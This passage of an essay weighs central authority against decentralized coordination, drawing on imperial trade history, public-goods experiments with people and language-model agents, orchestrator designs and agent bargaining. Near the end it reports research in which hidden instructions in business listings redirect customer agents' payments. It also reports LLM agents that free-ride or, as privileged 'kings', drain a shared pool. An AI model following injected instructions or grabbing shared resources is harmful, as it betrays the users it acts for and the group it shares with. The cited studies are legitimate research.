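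The very large estimate for imperial currencies probably includes much more than the effect of the currency. Of these variables, the currency was by far the best predictor of whether two places belonged to the same empire, and adding it raised the share of the variation in membership that the policies explained from 25% to 53%. Once the general measure of empire was removed, the currency estimate could include the effects of anything else that came with imperial rule, such as soldiers and courts. Mitchener and Weidenmier also suggest that the estimate reflects the introduction of money to African colonies where people had largely relied on barter. The estimates for imperial and voluntary currency unions are much closer when the same pairs are followed over time, although the 5% estimate for the voluntary ones is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

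They didn't estimate the effect of common law separately. Their language measure may capture some of it, because the settler colonies it counts as sharing Britain's language, such as Canada and New Zealand, also shared many British institutions. They did test whether railways had an extra effect inside empires, and found almost none.

In a simpler version of the model, two members of the British, French or German empire traded about three times as much with each other as other pairs did. The multiple was more than eight for the American empire and nearly twelve for the Spanish. Spain and the United States generally gave their colonies preferential tariffs, which may explain part of the gap. But Germany's colonies had open-door policies and charged German goods the same low or moderate duties as everyone else's. Their extra trade must have had another source, such as the currency, shipping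 links, German officials and merchants, or compulsion.

### More trade with the ruler can mean less trade overall

Tariff preferences can increase trade inside an empire by moving it away from outsiders. For example, after a ruler introduces preferences, a colony's sales to the ruler might rise from 10 to 24 while its sales to other countries fall from 30 to 14. Trade within the empire would more than double, but the colony's total sales would fall from 40 to 38. If the ruler's merchants became almost the only buyers, they might also pay lower prices.

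The preferences also affected relations between empires. In 1897 Britain's prime minister told the French ambassador that Britain would be less keen to annex territory if France were less protectionist, as Mitchener and Weidenmier note. So an empire that saved on transaction costs at home could raise everyone's security costs abroad. A national authority over AI developers could have a similar effect if foreign governments thought it was meant to help its own companies win.

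Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that some trade between ruler and colony may have rested on coercion instead of mutual exchange, and they don't claim to measure whether colonies were better off. Trade figures don't show whether the workers who produced the goods were free to leave. Exports from West Africa grew enormously as Britain and France extended their rule, but in some colonies settlers owned the land and employed local people at low wages to grow crops for export.

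### What remained when the rulers left

If trade between a colony and its ruler had depended entirely on the ruler's orders, it should have collapsed at independence. Head, Mayer and Ries (2010), in *The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence*, used data from 1948 to 2006 and found that independence had little effect on trade at first. After four decades, trade between a former colony and its former ruler was down by about 65%, or about 2.6% a year if the decline was steady.

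Trade between former colonies of the same empire fell by as much as trade with the ruler, which suggests that the colonies had relied on something they shared, not only on their ties to London or Paris. An earlier version of *The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence* suggests that they were losing trading capital, such as business networks or institutions. For example, a merchant in Dakar who knows an honest supplier in Marseille can keep buying from him after the French governor leaves, but once both retire, their successors may never meet.

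This is good evidence that much of the saving on transaction costs didn't need continuing command. It is weaker evidence that the saving could have arisen without an empire, since the networks grew up under imperial rule. The decline didn't necessarily hurt the former colonies, because some may have stopped buying from an expensive supplier that their ruler had favoured. Their trade with third countries also fell, by about 20%, so they didn't simply switch to other partners. That result is less certain than the others, since the earlier version found only small and unsystematic changes in this trade. Civil wars and poor economic policies after independence could also have reduced trade with everyone.

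Hostile separations, by contrast, caused large and immediate falls in trade. Algeria won its independence in 1962 after a war of nearly eight years in which hundreds of thousands of people died. It supplied 8.8% of French imports that year, and Head and colleagues open their paper with the later fall in its share. Anyone weighing up a central authority should therefore consider that a hostile ending can destroy cooperation both sides would have liked to keep.

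Rome built many of its roads to move soldiers, but they also carried trade. In *Roman Transport Network Connectivity and Economic Integration* (2022), Flückiger, Hornung and colleagues used excavated pottery to trace trade within the Roman Empire. Regions with better connections by road, river and sea traded more with each other. Companies still invest more across regions that the Roman network connected well, which Flückiger and colleagues attribute largely to later investment along the same routes and to cultural ties. But the study compares well-connected and poorly connected parts of one empire, so it shows what a transport network can do, but not whether independent states would have built a similar one.

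### Who paid for conquest and defence

Conquest is a security cost that people often leave out when they describe the peace that followed. German South West Africa, now Namibia, was one of the colonies with an open-door trade policy. Between 1904 and 1908, German forces responded to uprisings there by killing tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people, which Germany now acknowledges was genocide. A colony's trade policy doesn't show whether such killings took place. In the account of costs, they belong under L, the loss from an authority's abuse, and the victims had never agreed to accept that risk.

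Tribute can be harder to recognize as a cost, because a tax that moves 10 from a colony to its ruler leaves their combined income unchanged, as with Snidal's coercive leader. But the officials who collect it, the soldiers who protect them and the resistance it provokes all use up resources. An empire can therefore be profitable for its ruler while making the group as a whole poorer.

An empire can also be unprofitable for most people in the ruling country. *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), by the historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, examines who paid for the British Empire and who gained from it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. British taxpayers paid far more per head for defence than people in self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia, which had little reason to offer more because the British navy protected them anyway. India, by contrast,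 had to support a large army, which Britain also used elsewhere. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire brought no economic benefit to Britain as a whole, although some investors did well out of it while middle-class taxpayers bore much of the cost.

Britain would have had some of these defence costs even without colonies, because it imported much of its food and needed a navy to protect the ships. It also benefited from the empire in the First World War, when very large numbers of Indian, Canadian and Australian soldiers fought on its side. It is hard to say how much either point should lower estimates of what the empire cost Britain. But the contrast between Canada and India shows that a central authority doesn't automatically solve the free-rider problem. Britain could compel India to pay but was much less able to compel Canada, so the poorer country had less choice about its contribution.

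### Which savings needed a ruler

Empires provided several savings together, but their members didn't need an empire for all of them.

| Saving | Did it need domination? |
|---|---|
| Common currency | No. Independent countries formed currency unions and joined the gold standard |
| Common language for business | Not to keep using it. Empires did spread their languages, often by force |
| Free trade among members | No. The members of the European Union formed a customs union by treaty |
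| Business networks | Not in the short run, since they survived peaceful independence for years |
| Fewer arms for use in disputes | No, if rivals can agree on limits and check them |
| Fewer arms for deterrence | Partly. Inspection reduces the need, but only a ruler could remove most of it |

The last row gives the best argument for domination, and it applies mainly where a small advantage would be decisive. This argument is also the hardest to confirm from history. Peace inside an empire might mean that the ruler had removed the reasons to fight, or only that the subjects expected to lose if they fought. The great empires never ruled each other, so they kept arming against their equals, however much they saved on security at home.

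Most of what made trade easier under empires resembles a common test or a shared format for incident reports among AI developers. Once enough developers use such a standard, each has its own reason to keep using it, much as a merchant has a reason to accept the currency his customers use. A limit on training runs is more like disarmament, because a developer that cheats alone may gain a great deal. Evidence that empires increased trade therefore gives little support for a central authority over training. Supporters of such an authority have to show that a secret lead would be decisive, and that inspectors couldn't detect it in time for the other developers to respond.

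## Experiments on central and peer enforcement, with people and with language models

Empires changed currencies, tariffs, laws and armies together, so historians can rarely tell which change mattered. In a laboratory, researchers can vary who punishes cheating and keep everything else the same. Most use the public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a project that benefits the whole group.

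### One round of the game

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version of the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and simultaneously choose how many to contribute. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
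|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

A player gains 12 tokens by free riding on three contributors, so this is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. When people play it repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline.

Suppose that players can also see the contributions and then pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. If each of the three contributors spends 2, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 from contributing. But the contributors fall to 22 each, and the group's total falls from 116 to 92, so the punishment is worthwhile only if it changes behaviour in later rounds. Two contributors spending 2 tokens each would take away exactly what the free rider gained, so each contributor would prefer to leave the punishment to the other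 two, a problem Gowa also saw among states.

Alternatively, the players could fund a common enforcer before they know whether anyone will cheat. If this cost each player 2 tokens, each would earn 30 tokens under full cooperation instead of 32, whereas peer punishment costs nothing in a round without cheating. To make up for the fee, a common enforcer has to punish more reliably than the players would or choose its targets better.

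### People move to groups that can punish

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people play a 30-round contribution game in seven groups of 12. Before each round, every player joined either a community whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members couldn't. In the first round 37% chose the community with sanctions, and in the last round 93% did. By then, players with sanctions contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 for those without.

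Players who chose sanctions earned about 5.9 tokens a round less than the others before round five and about 5.8 more after it, so they needed roughly as many later rounds as early ones to break even. An authority that could put everyone under sanctions from the start might have shortened players' hesitation over choosing them, but not necessarily the early period of low earnings, when players were still learning that free riding would lose them tokens.

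*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact repetition of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results in five laboratories met all the criteria that the researchers had fixed in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions didn't earn significantly more in the last round than players without them, and in Oxford only 64% of players chose sanctions. The result is fairly solid, at least in Europe. But the punishers were ordinary group members, so the experiment shows that people will accept enforcement, not that they need a central enforcer.

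### Punishing the people who contribute

The best case for taking punishment away from peers comes from Herrmann and colleagues, who had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some cities, players punished those who matched or exceeded their own contributions about as harshly as they punished free riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities.

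| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence for some was weak, and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were much lower in cities where players punished contributors more (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is a likely reason for punishing contributors, since players who had just lost tokens often went on to punish contributors, who were the most likely to have punished them.

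Herrmann and colleagues regard this as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. Their data complicate that argument, because students punished contributors less in countries with a stronger rule of law and stronger disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging. Peer pressure seems to work best where good courts and police already exist. A group that badly needs a central enforcer may therefore also struggle to build an honest one, though a correlation across 16 cities can't establish that.

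When only one party can punish, the players it punishes can't retaliate. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* tested this arrangement with players who had unreliable information about each other's contributions. Punishment of contributors disappeared, but cooperation didn't rise. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015) let players move between institutions and varied how well they could observe contributions. Central punishment's success depended both on how well contributions could be observed and on avoiding misdirected punishment. An AI regulator that can't observe training runs well might similarly stop developers from retaliating against each other without getting them to slow down.

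### The price of a police force when nobody cheats

In *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010), Sigmund and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare peer punishment with a tax-funded police force. In the model, the police prevailed over peer punishment only if they also punished second-order free riders, people who contribute to the project but won't pay for enforcement. Groups with such a police force were more stable but poorer.

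Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested this with 100 people in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out of the project and receive a guaranteed €0.40, or join it and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among everyone who had joined. In the main version, players could pay €0.50 for the police before seeing what the others had contributed. Afterwards, they could also pay €0.50 for each individual they wanted to punish. Each payment to the police imposed a €1.00 fine on every free rider. After the first ten of the 25 rounds, the experimenters extended the fines to second-order free riders, who contributed to the project but did not pay for the police.

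In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and peer punishment almost vanished. The fines explain this, since a player who refuses to pay the police when the other four players do saves €0.50 but loses €4.00.

This arrangement was expensive for players and hard to escape. Each player earns €1.05 a round if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, but €0.55 if everyone also pays for the police, which is only €0.15 more than by staying out altogether. In groups that had police but no peer punishment, extending the fines increased cooperation but cut average earnings by about a third. In groups with both, where cooperation was already high, the extension reduced free riding and earnings without significantly raising cooperation.

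The size of this loss is weak evidence about real police forces. A player gained only €0.19 by free riding, because each contributor got back €0.31 of the €0.50, so one player's payment would have been enough to deter it and the other four added no deterrence. Traulsen and colleagues could have made the police cheaper, but then they couldn't have told whether players preferred stability to higher earnings. The experiment does show how a group can buy far more enforcement than it needs when any member who stops paying becomes a target. A proposal for an AI authority should therefore specify who could shrink it if developers turned out to be complying anyway.

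### Who appoints the enforcer

People also respond to how an enforcer got the job. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a version of the public goods game with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) notes that the cooperatives existed before the experiment. The farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one picked at random. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute this to the legitimacy that some people derive from their position in a group.

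*Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which punishment worked better when it came from peers than from a central authority. According to the same article, an authority elected by the group does better than peers. Studies that compare peers with an appointed enforcer may therefore underestimate what an enforcer the group accepts could do, and we can learn little about externally imposed enforcers from studies of elected ones.

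Groups can also create an authority without a formal election. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), people could hand their power to punish to another player. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer the power kept cooperating. Contributors who didn't want to punish anyone gave it to members who did. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), players transferred no power but tacitly left the punishing to the strongest member, who did it even at a net loss and so behaved more like Kindleberger's generous leader than Gilpin's self-interested one.

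An authority over AI developers would have more trouble establishing legitimacy than one in a farming cooperative, because most of the people who bear the risk are not the ones it would regulate. Companies might more readily accept the decisions of an inspector they elected, but critics of an AI cartel would have good reason to distrust that inspector. If a government made the appointment instead, the public might trust the inspector more and the companies less.

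### Language models in the same games

In GovSim, an early simulation from 2024, AI agents running on language models shared a resource such as a fishery and had to limit their catches so that it could recover. Agents running on smaller models usually exhausted it. In *Artificial Leviathan*, also from 2024, agents struggling to survive fought at first and later submitted to a sovereign who brought peace. This illustrates Hobbes's argument, but the agents had probably absorbed that argument in training, so the result isn't independent evidence for it.

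In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents the same choice Gürerk and colleagues had given people. The agents played 15 rounds and couldn't talk to each other. Some ran on ordinary language models and others on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all of them contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if none contributed.

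| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Average earnings | Earnings if nobody had punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 47.5 |

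The last column is calculated from the paper's averages. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's wealth, and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so the gap between the last two columns is roughly the wealth that punishment destroyed.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models cooperated less. Agents running on o1-mini explained that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff. But contributions alone are a misleading measure of success. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini and still earned less. It earned less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if every agent had free-ridden, because punishment cost each agent about ten tokens a round. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama and earned more, with almost no punishment.

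The high-effort figures come from a single run, and all these models are now old. But no model punished more often than it rewarded, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward.

More recent work also finds that agents are poor at punishing each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four played with the same 0.4 return as Herrmann's students. The option to punish slightly reduced contributions. Agents that contributed more tended to be punished more, except with the 32-billion-parameter model, which targeted low contributors. Agents showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. A central enforcer could still target punishment better than such agents, but it would have hardly any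 feuds to prevent.

Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer that someone else enforce them. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs and never proposed that an agent pay to punish another. All the penalties they proposed were administrative, to be carried out by the simulation or an overseer. Rules that the researchers evolved from outside did include peer punishment. The agents may have recognised that peers shirk punishing each other, or they may just have been imitating human rulebooks, in which officials usually impose the fines.

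### Mediators, sanctions and top-down rule

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of mechanisms. In its simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that traded properly could gain 4 points a round, but any agent could accept a delivery and send nothing back. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to maximise its own total and told it that it owed the others nothing.

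Agents could always talk. On top of this, Ng and Shen tested eight conditions over 200 rounds, while adding up to 16 hostile agents:

- talk alone
- public reputation scores
- binding contracts with a penalty for breach
- fines that agents imposed on each other at their own expense
- a court that heard complaints
- the right to cut ties with a trading partner
- top-down governance with escalating penalties
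- a mediator

The mediator did best. Agents proposed and voted on designs for it at the start, then decided trade by trade whether to use it. When both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it could complete the trade on fair terms, so neither side could cheat. Ng and Shen then rewrote the attackers' instructions six times to find a weakness. The most effective version cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market recovered.

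This mediator is central in that one program handles everyone's trades, but it has no power over an agent that declines to use it. It also prevents cheating instead of punishing it, which it can do because the goods pass through it. An AI developer can't hand over its restraint the way a trader hands over goods, so a mediator for pacing would need control of something that developers can't train without, such as computing power. That would make it much closer to a regulator.

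Cutting ties can also work without a central authority. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which the cooperation rate rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents had reputations and could drop partners who cheated. They also cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that no mechanism can get self-interested agents to fully reach the best joint outcome when contracts leave gaps, although agents that care about the group can reach it. Developers can try to build such agents, an option that designers of human institutions don't have.

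Agents that govern themselves by vote can struggle to make hard decisions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs, and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the fishery couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing members, but almost always voted them down. A central authority could have imposed such a law and saved more agents, but it would also have decided which ones to sacrifice. Many people would consider the agents' refusal the better choice.

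### A king with no duties

Giving one agent power without a job attached worked badly. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment with people into a simulation called SovSim, in which four agents draw money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version, all four agents are equal. In the others, one agent sees what the rest have taken before it acts. A boss has the same withdrawal limit as everyone else, while a king may take everything that is left.

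| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% |
| A boss | 47% |
| A king | 23% |
| A king who also announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 13% |

These are averages over six of the eleven models that Borah tested, with five runs each. Results varied widely between models. Under a king, the pool survived every run with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5, though it survived every GPT-5 run under a boss.

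Ruining the pool is bad for the king too, so greed alone doesn't explain these collapses. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. Suppose each of the other three takes $15, leaving $75. A king that also takes $15 earns 20 points, and the pool refills, so it can earn 240 points over the game. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points once and then nothing. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took about 96% of what was left and the game ended after one round. In the runs that lasted, the kings running on GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round and then took a large share, like Olson's ruler, who is moderate only while he expects to stay in power.

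Borah's results suggest that giving one AI agent privileged access to a shared resource is risky. They are weaker evidence against central enforcement, because the king could not fine or restrain the other agents. An orchestrator has a different role, assigning and checking work, and has its own drawbacks.

### Powers and exits that the experimenter fixes

In all these games, the experimenter decides what an enforcer may do. Traulsen's police were a payment rule, so they couldn't keep the taxes or fine players who criticised them. Even Borah's king couldn't change the rules to give itself more power. So the games can help estimate an authority's running costs and its effect on cooperation, but not the chance that a real enforcer would abuse its position or seize more power. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to testing those risks, with agents that compete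 for power in groups with managers, elections and punishment, though the designers still define what a manager is.

Players in these experiments also had limited ways to leave. Gürerk's participants could change communities every round, but both communities belonged to the same experiment. Traulsen's could take their €0.40 and stay out, which did no harm to those who remained. A developer that moved abroad to escape a regulator could keep training dangerous models, and the companies it left behind would still be exposed to the risk. A stricter regulator would give developers more reason to leave, but no fine in these experiments drove a player beyond the enforcer's reach.

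## Whether AI agents coordinate better under one orchestrator

The agents in those experiments mostly competed with each other. When a company puts several agents on one job, they usually share a goal, and the company mainly needs to divide the work sensibly and catch mistakes. It can appoint an orchestrator to do this or leave it to the agents as a group.

### What a hub saves and where it jams

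Comparing a hub with all 499,500 possible links among a thousand agents overstates the hub's usefulness, because unused links require no coordination. If each agent needs only four partners, the group uses 2,000 links without a hub and 1,000 with one.

Agents also have shared protocols, a kind of common standard that needs no central authority. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists several. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent lets them message each other. Google also worked with more than 60 organisations on a protocol that lets agents make payments with signed authorisation. IBM has its own messaging protocol for agents, so some agents may have to support more than one.

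Even with a common protocol, two agents can end up doing the same job. An orchestrator can give them different jobs, check their results before other agents rely on them, and cut off an agent that keeps failing.

A single orchestrator can also become a bottleneck. Suppose each agent reports once a minute and the orchestrator needs one second to check a report. It can keep up with 60 agents, but a thousand would send it almost 17 minutes of work every minute. Adding layers of orchestrators spreads out this work. If each orchestrator handles ten others or ten agents, a thousand agents need 111 orchestrators and 1,110 links. But the top orchestrator sees an agent's report only after two other orchestrators have summarised it. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that matter, the top orchestrator gets 81% of them. And if the top orchestrator misunderstands the task, all thousand agents may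 do the wrong work.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) likens the diseconomies of scale in multi-agent systems to those in companies. It recommends comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent is worth its cost. Coase applied much the same test to each extra transaction inside a firm.

### Teams with and without a boss

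*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so a team whose agents exchanged more messages had fewer tokens left for the task.

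| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Extra turns compared with one agent | Spread of errors (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | They don't; a program joins their answers together without comparing them | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent debates with every other | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the task and checks the results | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct contact between agents | 515% | 5.1 |

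The centralised teams needed slightly more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than the decentralised ones, so the hub saved no communication. It could hardly have done so in teams this small, because the main comparison used at most four agents, and three agents have three links whether they talk in pairs or through a hub.

Errors spread least under an orchestrator, but the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 exaggerates what a user would notice, because these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The spread of errors also didn't significantly predict success once they controlled for other measures, such as efficiency.

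The kind of task mattered much more than the choice between an orchestrator and a debate:

| Task | One agent succeeds | Centralised team succeeds | Decentralised team succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

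On the sixth set of tasks, which included system administration and security work, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and a single agent 34.4%. Averaged over all six sets, the single agent succeeded slightly more often than the centralised teams, at 45.5% to 43.9%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft involves looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall, in that order. A centralised team assigned one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third had anything useful to do. The agents' discussion took up tokens that a single agent would have used on the task.

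Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether extra agents would help in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set they tested. If it holds generally, better models will reduce the need for teams on any given task, with or without an orchestrator.

However, the statistical support for this is weaker than they claim. They ran a stricter test that accounted for related results within the same set of tasks. A single agent's performance remained significant, but this shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The evidence that extra agents help less on easy tasks held up less well. Their formula is probably more useful for choosing an arrangement than for explaining why it works. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of the combinations they had held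 back, compared with 20% for a random choice.

They also mixed strong and weak models in the same team, but only on the web research tasks. Centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. Teams of OpenAI and Google models did worse when mixed, so this doesn't show that a weak orchestrator is an advantage. But a company with a limited budget might do better to spend it on the workers.

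None of these teams had more than nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications, where token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose as coordination used more of the tokens. Total token use rose throughout, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall. These results give good reason to doubt that adding agents always helps, but they can't show how a thousand agents would behave.

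### If bargaining costs almost nothing

Cheap agents might instead reduce the need for anyone to be in charge. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that many transaction costs are labour costs, which AI could lower radically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. But AI also makes supervision cheaper, so by Williamson's reasoning, the need for central authority falls only if the cost of bargaining falls by more than the cost of giving orders.

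Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for bargaining in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He argues that a planner can't know what each household would put up with, because much of this knowledge is local and people reveal it only through their choices. Governments have relied on blunt rules because millions of people couldn't negotiate with each other. Krier imagines giving each person an agent to negotiate for them. If your child had asthma, your agent would quote a price for diesel trucks to enter your street, and a truck's agent would pay it or find another route. If a neighbour needed to get to hospital, all the agents on the street could drop their prices.

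A developer who needs every homeowner's consent poses a harder problem, because any one owner can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns these into a single offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that owners have no reason to exaggerate, since doing so can make the deal fail and doesn't increase their share.

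The owner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating it, as long as she doesn't exceed the developer's limit. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 each, the tenth would accept $12,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $15,000. If everyone is honest, the lowest price they all accept is $12,000. If the tenth owner claims to need $14,000, all ten get $14,000. Faster negotiation doesn't solve this, because the parties still don't know each other's true limits. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary scheme can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade when valuations are private, unless an outsider subsidises it.

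Krier also suggests that owners pay a regular tax on the value they claim, and that any coalition blocking a project compensate those who lose out as a result. Both would discourage bluffing, but hold-outs have no reason to make either payment voluntarily, so someone would need the power to collect them.

Krier leaves several other jobs to the state. It has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because that affects who ends up richer. It also has to provide courts to enforce the agents' contracts and forbid risks that nobody can put a price on, such as the release of a pathogen. His proposal takes away much of what a central authority does now, but not its power to compel. A training run that might cause a catastrophe would also be a risk for the state to forbid.

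Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious about the benefits. They expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would be better off overall. A reader of Krier's essay gave the example of job applications. An application that takes an evening to write shows that the applicant is interested, but if an agent can send hundreds, employers have more applications to read and learn less from each.

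### What happened in a simulated market

Bansal and colleagues built a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to find a suitable restaurant, ask about prices and amenities, and pay. A purchase that missed any requirement was worthless to the customer.

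GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each agent the three best matches. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still beat a strategy of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking its amenities, so the conversations produced useful information.

Agents made worse choices when they had more options. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and some never waited for a second. A restaurant in such a market would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving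 its food.

Some businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, invented reviews, or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may do better. The agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so a dishonest business didn't lose its reputation as it might in a real market.

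No agent in this market took orders, but every search, message and payment went through one central server. The server's operator could reduce the rush to be first by holding offers until several had arrived and then showing them together. This would require control over when messages were delivered, but not over what anyone bought. A less scrupulous operator could use the same control to favour businesses that paid it. Easier bargaining may therefore shift power from orchestrators to platforms.

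### Identity, liability and enforcement

A bad reputation matters only if a cheat can't easily get a new name. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 from each trade, while a cheat earns 5 but then has to take a new name. If names are free, cheating always earns more. If a new name costs more than 4, an honest agent earns at least as much as a cheat, so honesty makes sense even for an agent that cares only about its next trade. But this requires somebody to issue names and charge for them.

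Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two ways to verify the people behind agents. Each platform could control access by making users prove who they are before dealing with anyone, although one user might still flood the platform with agents. Biometric or other checks could instead establish that a distinct person is behind each agent, but this works only if most people adopt them. This second approach needs a common standard, and perhaps a government to persuade people to use it.

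Users also need to know whom their own agent is working for. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a customer who is happy with a deal can't tell whether it was the best available, or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. If the customer has to check the agent's work, the agent saves them less effort.

The cost of settling liability is harder to lower. When an agent signs a ruinous contract, the loss might fall on its owner, the company that built it, or the platform. The agents can't settle this between themselves because they have no money of their own to lose. Krier accepts that liability law needs work, including on how to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

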